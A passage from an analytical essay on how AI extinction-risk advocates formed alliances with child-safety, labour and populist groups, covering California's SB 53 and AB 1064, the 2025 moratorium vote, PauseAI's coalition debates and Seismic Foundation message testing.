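Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53. It too applied to frontier models, meaning the most powerful ones, and used the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called it "much narrower than its predecessor". The main differences were these:

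| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Developers with the fullest duties | Those whose model cost over $100 million to train | Those with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Harm covered | Mass casualties, $500 million of damage, or comparable harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
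| Releasing a dangerous model | Prohibited if the risk was unreasonable | No set standard, but the developer must publish how it assesses and limits the risk |
| Outcome | Vetoed, 29 September 2024 | Signed, 29 September 2025 |

SB 53 also requires developers to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days and protects some employees who warn about catastrophic risk. The largest penalty is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company with $500 million in revenue.

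Encode and Economic Security California Action also sponsored this bill, along with a newer group called the Secure AI Project. The committee's list of registered supporters shows a broad coalition. It includes the Existential Risk Observatory and Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be working against their developers, as well as the iron workers' union, Mothers Against Media Addiction and the Parents Television and Media Council. The AI company Anthropic and the state's labour federation are also on the list, but SAG-AFTRA and NOW are not.

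Child-safety groups now played a much larger part. On 24 September, Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations, including Common Sense Media and Suicide Awareness Voices of Education, wrote to Newsom, saying they had "worked for years" on the damage done by social media. None of the signatories had extinction risk as its main subject. The groups argued that policymakers had failed to act fifteen years earlier, when social media was new, and that some of the same companies were now leading the race to build advanced AI. They said that if rules like SB 53's had existed then, whistleblowers such as Frances Haugen, who exposed Facebook's internal research, could have come forward years sooner.

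The argument about timing is fair, because lawmakers learned late what the social media companies knew, and SB 53 makes AI companies publish information early. But the bill would do little about the harm these groups know best. Social media hurt children one at a time, while SB 53 is about single incidents with more than 50 victims or over $1 billion of damage. An employee who revealed that a chatbot was encouraging eating disorders would not be reporting a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it. The signatories reasoned that millions of young people already use products built on the most advanced models, so those models need to be safe. That is also true, but a company could comply with SB 53 and still sell a chatbot that harms teenagers.

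What the child-safety groups stood to gain was a precedent for making AI companies disclose risks, and perhaps help with their own bill.

Newsom signed SB 53 five days after the letter. The announcement from the Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), gave most of the credit to an expert report he had commissioned after vetoing SB 1047 in 2024. The new bill followed that report closely and required much less of companies than SB 1047 had. Those changes are probably enough to explain why he signed it, though the letter made the bill easier to present as protection for families.

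### Encode and AB 1064

Encode worked on present-day AI harms before it took up catastrophic risk. Sneha Revanur founded it in 2020, when she was 15, to oppose Proposition 25, a California ballot measure. As The Hindu described it, the measure would have replaced cash bail with an algorithm that assessed each defendant's risk. This was a typical AI ethics concern, similar to the sentencing software Crawford had written about in 2016. Voters rejected the measure. Three years later Encode was writing joint letters with the Future of Life Institute, and by 2025 it had sponsored two bills on frontier models. Revanur's coalition came to include, in the words of her interviewer Qureshi, "family-first conservatives, grieving mothers, Hollywood actors, and AI safety researchers".

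In 2025 Encode also supported AB 1064, a bill on children and companion chatbots, which are designed to act as a friend or partner. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan wrote it and Common Sense Media sponsored it. According to Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025), the bill would bar companies from offering such a chatbot to anyone under 18 unless it had guardrails against encouraging self-harm, holding sexual conversations or giving mental health advice. Adam Billen, Encode's vice president of public policy, cited two teenagers who had died by suicide after using chatbots and, without mentioning extinction, said that AI "could become far more dangerous for children than social media ever was".

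This is the clearest case of the second way of joining forces, and the two groups publicly supported each other's bills. Common Sense Media named Encode among AB 1064's backers on 8 September and signed the letter for SB 53 sixteen days later. Bauer-Kahan chaired the Assembly committee that heard SB 53 that same month. Each group had good reason to want the other's bill to do well, though none of this proves they made a bargain.

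AB 1064 would have let a company offer a companion chatbot to children only if it was "not foreseeably capable" of the listed harms, as Tech Policy Press' *Newsom Sides With Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff* reported. SB 53 is less strict and lets a developer release a model as long as it explains its precautions. Many people who fear extinction would like the stricter rule for the most powerful models, so the precedent AB 1064 could have set may have been another reason for them to support it.

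Newsom vetoed AB 1064 on 13 October 2025, saying that such broad restrictions "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of chatbots (Newsday, 2025). Hours earlier he had signed a rival bill, SB 243, which requires platforms to remind users that they are talking to a chatbot. He promised another bill on children's AI safety for the following year (Axios, *California's next AI chatbots fight*, 2025). Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed the veto on a multimillion-dollar lobbying campaign (*Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation*, 2025).

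The result in 2025 was roughly the reverse of 2024. The frontier-model bill became law, while the child-safety groups lost the bill they cared about most, AB 1064, even though paediatricians, the California Catholic Conference and the state's attorney general supported it. How much a bill would restrict what companies can sell seems to predict whether it becomes law better than whether it addresses present harms.

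Encode is also unusual among catastrophic-risk groups because it spent its first years on algorithmic bias. Its support for AB 1064 was partly a return to work on present-day harms, so that support is weaker evidence of a change of view than it would be from an organisation founded to prevent extinction.

### The vote against the state-law moratorium

Bills like these would have achieved much less if Congress had stopped states from enforcing them. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. It threatened laws on deepfakes and chatbots as well as laws on frontier models, so people with very different worries all had reason to oppose it.

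The opponents included much of the populist right. Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, attacked the proposal on his *War Room* programme as a gift to technology companies. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders to oppose it. Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, warned that it would leave children unprotected. Musicians were defending Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, which protects people's voices from AI imitation. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, championed their cause.

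Catastrophic-risk groups also campaigned publicly against the moratorium, including Encode, the Future of Life Institute and Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that works on both present and catastrophic risks.

On 29 June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a five-year version of the moratorium that exempted laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses, provided that those laws did not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics thought this condition would cancel out the exemptions. Blackburn abandoned the deal the next day, saying that the provision could let large technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". She then joined the Democrat Maria Cantwell in proposing an amendment to remove the moratorium. The Senate passed the amendment by 99 votes to 1 early on 1 July, with Cruz voting in favour.

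Encode says that Sunny Gandhi, now its co-executive director, "led successful efforts to defeat federal preemption provisions", which would have overridden state law. He and others may well have helped to organise the opposition, but it is hard to show from the public record of this vote that he led it. The margin isn't good evidence, because senators had little reason to defend the moratorium once the deal had collapsed. The decisive event was Blackburn's change of mind, and none of the three groups she named was worried mainly about extinction. Catastrophic-risk groups can fairly claim a share of the lobbying, but they would have had a much harder time without governors, parents and Bannon's audience, who would probably have fought the moratorium anyway.

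The failed deal also shows how concessions to some members can split such a coalition. With tighter exemptions, the deal might have satisfied child-safety groups and musicians while leaving states unable to enforce a law like SB 53. Trump revived the idea in December 2025, when he signed an executive order against state AI laws and asked for federal legislation that would override many of them, but not those that protect children.

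### The Statement on Superintelligence

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. The signatories called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", AI that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. They wanted it to last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

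This was again the first way of joining forces, in which people from outside the catastrophic-risk community backed a demand aimed at preventing catastrophe. Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement in 2023, signed this one too. So did Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, Prince Harry and his wife Meghan, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Joseph Gordon-Levitt, one of the actors who had campaigned for SB 1047.

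The statement's short preamble gave signatories a choice of concerns, including economic obsolescence, the loss of freedom and dignity, threats to national security, and extinction. Signing committed them to little because the statement did not specify who would enforce the prohibition, how public support would be measured, or which research would have to stop. Bannon and Rice could agree on it without settling those questions, but a legislator drafting a bill from it would have to answer all of them.

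## Objections from inside the community, and groups that changed course

When the *Statement on Superintelligence* came out, people worried about extinction were arguing over whether to recruit the public. Some weeks earlier, in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025), the AI policy researcher and writer Anton Leicht had asked funders to stay well away from building a popular movement. He saw signs that one was starting in the protests of PauseAI, a volunteer network that wants a global halt to frontier AI development, and in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's then forthcoming book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He thought such a movement would probably do more harm than good, even by the standards of people who share its fears.

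### Capture by more popular causes

Leicht starts from the fact that nobody yet knows much about which policies would make advanced AI safe. The right policies change as Chinese models catch up, or as companies move computing power from training models to running them. A movement founded to demand a pause at the level of GPT-4, or a legal threshold of 10^25 training operations, would have been campaigning for something unworkable by 2025. A small group of experts can drop a demand quickly, but members of a mass movement often feel betrayed when their leaders do.

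Other movements can change their demands because they can measure the harm they want to reduce. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see how many people were dying. Nobody can see whether the risk of extinction is falling. Leicht expected that leaders who couldn't explain what to ask for next would lose control to members with clearer and more popular grievances about big companies, bias or the environment. Politicians could then satisfy the demand for "AI regulation" with laws that do nothing about extinction.

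Leicht also worried about public support sponsored by donors. A politician who gets 5,000 calls about AI takes them as a sign that many more people feel the same way. If it comes out that a donor organised the callers, the politician learns much less from them and may start to doubt the genuine ones too. Leicht thought senators had dropped the moratorium on state AI laws because they believed the opposition was real. If safety groups had spent the previous months building up the populist right, he thought, the moratorium's supporters could have argued that the opposition was sponsored.

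Leicht's alternative was a mixture of narrow organisations, each speaking for people with a particular concern. He cited Encode, which had combined youth advocacy with legislation on child sexual abuse material, and suggested other groups for labour and for artists' copyright. So he objected to a single popular organisation under the banner of "AI safety", not to the bill-by-bill alliances of 2024 and 2025. His alternative works only if the narrow groups are what they appear to be. A parents' group that extinction-risk donors set up just to have parents on their side would be open to the same accusation.

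Matilda da Rui and Maxime Fournes (2026), in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, made PauseAI's case to its critics on LessWrong. One commenter, TsviBT, repeated a different fear of capture that had come up in a group chat, without fully agreeing with it. The fear was that AI companies could set up a sham self-regulatory body, get it a say in which research is allowed, and shut out everyone but themselves. The precedent was the Interstate Commerce Commission, which American reformers created to protect the public from the railways, and which the railways may have ended up using to suppress competition.

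Da Rui and Fournes mostly rely on PauseAI's structure to prevent this. National chapters adopt the same core positions, and the central organisation can withdraw their right to use the name. Fournes, who is PauseAI's chief executive, also argued that a movement built around one precise demand is much harder to capture. That is a reasonable answer to the group chat but a weaker one to Leicht, who complained that precise demands go out of date. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that they would back a better measure than a pause if one emerged, but PauseAI has never had to ask its volunteers to accept such a change.

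Alex McCoy, who works on alliances with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, gave the most direct reply to Leicht in Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026). He said Congress would deal with AI one way or another, and whichever organised constituencies turned up would shape the law. He argued that persuasion alone would never match the industry's money and influence. Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI political funds, had reported raising more than $75 million. John Sherman, a former television producer who runs the AI Risk Network, worries mainly about extinction but wants campaigners to run "full speed ahead" towards people concerned about their children or about data centres. He said people who refused to take such "side roads" were making no progress.

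McCoy is probably right that extinction risk needs allies with votes, but he doesn't show that those allies would use their influence on it. A union that can fill a hearing room over job losses will want action on job losses, and extinction risk will be included only if somebody has negotiated for it beforehand. Leicht admitted to Transformer that there was a "huge epistemic gap" between insiders and everyone else, and that he had no solution to it.

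Leicht also warned that a movement's worst moments damage the respectable organisations near it, and Sherman's own career gives this some support. The Center for AI Safety hired Sherman to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he called burning down the labs the "proper reaction" to the AI race. He said he regretted the language. In April 2026 police arrested a man over a Molotov cocktail thrown at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. The suspect had reportedly posted in PauseAI's public chat, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Both cases involved fear of extinction, so they support being careful about how one talks to the public about extinction much more than they support avoiding alliances with parents and unions.

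### How much an ally has to understand

Minh Nguyen, who left climate activism for AI safety in 2021, objected to broad alliances for a different reason. He told Transformer (*Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, 2025) that passionate people who understand the situation badly would overwhelm the safety side. His example was data centres' water use, where the two groups can barely agree on the facts.

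AI researcher Andrew Critch uses the term "conflationary alliance" for a group that stays together because its members mean different things by the same word. "AI safety", for example, can mean preventing a chatbot from embarrassing the company that sells it, or preventing a superintelligence from killing everyone. Critch warned that recruiters for large alliances tend to blur such terms, and that technical researchers who accept this may misjudge how their work will be used. An alliance for "safety" could then win money and laws for well-behaved chatbots and count that as progress in preventing human extinction.

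One LessWrong commenter accused people worried about extinction of deliberately blurring present-day harms with extinction risk to gain influence with the left. The commenter also alleged that safety staff at OpenAI had blurred protecting the brand with protecting humanity because it helped them inside the company. Another commenter gave a more innocent explanation, that researchers can't run an experiment on a future catastrophe, so they study a small present-day analogue and mention the catastrophe to explain why they did the work. Both may well happen, though the second would continue even if nobody wanted an alliance.

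In 2026 another LessWrong commenter argued that a coalition of people confused about the problem couldn't win anything worth having. The commenter wanted people to understand that the labs are trying to build literal superintelligence, that no science exists for controlling its motives, and that competition makes it hard for any company or country to stop alone. Because listeners tend to picture a better chatbot instead, the commenter thought talk of present harms with no link to that problem was "more of a distraction than a help". This reversed the 2023 complaint that talk of catastrophic risk distracted from present harms.

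The commenter would have felt differently if a good, politically feasible policy already existed and only lacked supporters. But the policies that might be enough were measures like forbidding individuals to own more than eight GPUs, the chips used to train AI, or negotiating an international pause with China. The commenter thought nobody would accept those without a fairly accurate idea of what was at stake.

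The commenter was replying to someone who had reported, based on conversations with "quite a few people", that most people in AI safety liked the idea of using other worries about AI as a "force multiplier on shared policy goals". PauseAI UK, which Joseph Miller leads, also includes other worries in its plans. It treats job automation and killer robots as serious in themselves and as a stepping stone to the risk of extinction.

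Which of them is right depends on the policy. If the goal is a law that makes developers pay for the damage their systems do, a voice actor who has never thought about superintelligence is as useful a supporter as anyone, because she would want that law anyway. If the goal is a limit of eight GPUs, she would be giving something up because of a danger she doesn't believe in, and would probably leave when the industry offered her a copyright bill. Much of this quarrel is therefore about how drastic the measures have to be. People who think liability and disclosure would help a good deal can work with almost any ally, while those who think only a worldwide halt would be enough need allies who understand why it is necessary.

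PauseAI US tried to get round the difficulty by uniting people around the drastic measure itself. The group, which Holly Elmore founded and runs, has described itself as a coalition of people who want to pause frontier training "for whatever reason they may have". It counts artists, SAG-AFTRA members, climate activists and campaigners against deepfakes among them, though most of its leaders mainly fear extinction. Felix De Simone, its organising director, told Transformer that newcomers have to agree with the group's proposed solutions. PauseAI, the separate international organisation, lists the same rule among its values: "Diversity in risks, uniformity in desires."

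Calling for a pause avoids the confusion over words like "safety", since everyone knows roughly what a pause is. Coalition members may still disagree about when it should end. An illustrator might be content once companies had to pay for training data, while someone who fears extinction would want the pause to last until researchers can control a superintelligence, which could take decades. A coalition can put off that argument until a pause is in place. A critic in the EA Forum thread *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* expected trouble sooner, arguing that there are a great many possible AI policies and that environmentalists, copyright lobbyists and ethicists needn't want the same ones.

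### The artists' group and the London march

An organiser who had spent about a year at PauseAI's international body, PauseAI Global, reported in 2025 that recruiting people through other concerns had failed. The organiser had expected it to work as it sometimes does with veganism, where people give up meat for the environment and later accept the moral argument. PauseAI got the administrators of "Artists Against Generative AI", a Facebook group with 80,000 members, to share its material, but nobody took it up. Some media campaigns about copyright also got little attention, and the organiser wasn't sure why.

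The organiser now wants the threat of extinction "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI does, though the group can still protest about current events. When Google DeepMind broke safety commitments made at a summit in Seoul, PauseAI protested outside the company and gave extinction as a main reason to care on its signs and in its speeches and comic sketch. Over 60 British politicians signed PauseAI UK's open letter on the same subject, so a demand motivated by the threat of extinction can evidently attract people who support it for other reasons.

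The failed outreach to artists is useful evidence, mainly because the person who reported it had wanted it to succeed, but it consists of one post in one group and a few press campaigns. Da Rui and Fournes cite research from the 1980s which found that movements recruit largely through existing relationships, and that personal ties were a better predictor than conviction of which applicants turned up for a dangerous civil-rights campaign. That research suggests that a stranger's post in a Facebook group is one of the least promising ways to recruit anyone. PauseAI also seems to have offered the artists no help with their own concerns, whereas SAG-AFTRA supported SB 1047 in a year when it was also winning laws on digital replicas.

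PauseAI UK had more success in February 2026 with a partner that already had its own supporters. It joined Pull the Plug, a new group concerned with the existing harms of AI, to organise a march past the offices of OpenAI and other companies in King's Cross, London. About 300 people came, and PauseAI UK says each group brought half of them. If so, PauseAI UK brought about 150 people, when a year earlier its largest protest had drawn fewer than 50. It called the march a great success for coalition building between two historically opposed interests.

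Accounts differ on whether anyone changed their mind. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that at the assembly after the march, people who had come because of current harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord". A commenter who had been there disagreed, saying that people had sat at tables of about eight and listed their concerns, and that extinction was on some of the lists because some of those present already believed in that risk. The commenter added that the organisers had agreed to demand a pause before the march began. The commenter supported such collaborations but complained that PauseAI's own speaker hadn't mentioned extinction.

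The organiser from PauseAI Global had feared that omission, and it happened without a takeover. The membership of PauseAI's Australian chapter suggests that the temptation to make it must be strong. One of the chapter's directors estimated that about half the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other risks or grievances. The chapter still tries to bring every conversation with a politician or journalist back to extinction. Its directors evidently think they can recruit people through other concerns and still lobby on extinction, and so far the members who joined for those concerns don't seem to have stopped them.

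PauseAI and PauseAI US fell out later in 2026 over attacks on people's character rather than over alliances. The international organisation objected to the attacks, according to *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, a LessWrong post that reproduced the email to volunteers.

### What the Seismic Foundation measured

Both camps could use better evidence about what moves the public, and many of them cite the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing professionals who now work on AI safety. On 20 and 21 October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues ran the foundation's online message test with 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each of which showed four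 of the 18 messages at random and asked which was the most compelling and which the least. Each person therefore saw each message three or four times.

Of the six themes, jobs came first, children also did well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24, so Transformer was wrong to report that extinction was last on the public's list of concerns "across every demographic". The results are also not a list of concerns, because respondents were comparing sentences, and a theme can come last in a forced choice even if everybody is worried about it.

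In June 2025 Seismic surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that 57% were concerned about what AI would do to jobs and 60% about its effect on relationships. Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls, including Seismic's, were concerned about losing control of AI. The public doesn't seem to find extinction much less worrying than unemployment, but it finds messages about extinction less persuasive than messages about children.

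For people like McCoy and Sherman, this is good evidence that a campaigner who wants signatures should open with jobs or children. It doesn't show whether the signatories would go on to support a treaty on superintelligence, which the 2026 LessWrong commenter doubted. It is also of little use to the organiser who gave up on copyright, since copyright wasn't one of the themes. The winning theme, jobs, has a weakness too, because people in Seismic's focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Children may be the safer choice, because messages about them scored well whatever the wording.

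Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One message about an AI therapist that "made me doubt what's even real anymore" lowered the average score for mental health. Without it, the theme scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst about equally often. A cleverer message about extinction might also have scored higher, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

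### What the campaigns put first

PauseAI's guide for its spokespeople fits the Seismic result fairly well. It advises them to start with what people already see, such as AI writing emails or replacing customer service workers, rather than with science fiction, and then to explain that much more powerful systems are on the way. PauseAI's *Core Positions*, which every chapter must adopt, accepts that bias, disinformation and job loss are real but calls it "a fundamental error" to address only today's harms. The speaker in London seems to have talked about present-day AI and left out the warning about more powerful systems.

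The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, also changed course, but in a different direction. In early 2024 it moved its main effort from technical research to policy and communications. MIRI (2024) said its objective was to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, and observed that policymakers deal mostly in compromise, which MIRI didn't intend to do. In a line that readers of *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* picked out on LessWrong, it accepted that officials might ignore it or stop inviting it for a while, and valued its reputation as "straight shooters with a clear and uncomplicated agenda". MIRI had decided that it needed the public, but it still didn't favor broad coalitions. It hasn't avoided populists, though, and in February 2026 Yudkowsky and Soares received Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in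 Berkeley.

ControlAI, a British non-profit, also campaigns on extinction directly and pays popular video makers to help. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), its own YouTube channel had just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026, while a single paid collaboration got 1.6 million. One of the videos was titled "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You". Evidently many people will watch a video about extinction if it features a presenter they like. Seismic was asking what would get people to act, so these view counts don't contradict its findings.

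Even this approach depends on people who don't share the fear. ControlAI sponsored an episode of SciShow, Hank Green's science channel, that got 1.8 million views. Green told the newspaper that he took all the points of view seriously but leaned towards "it's silly to think AI would kill us".
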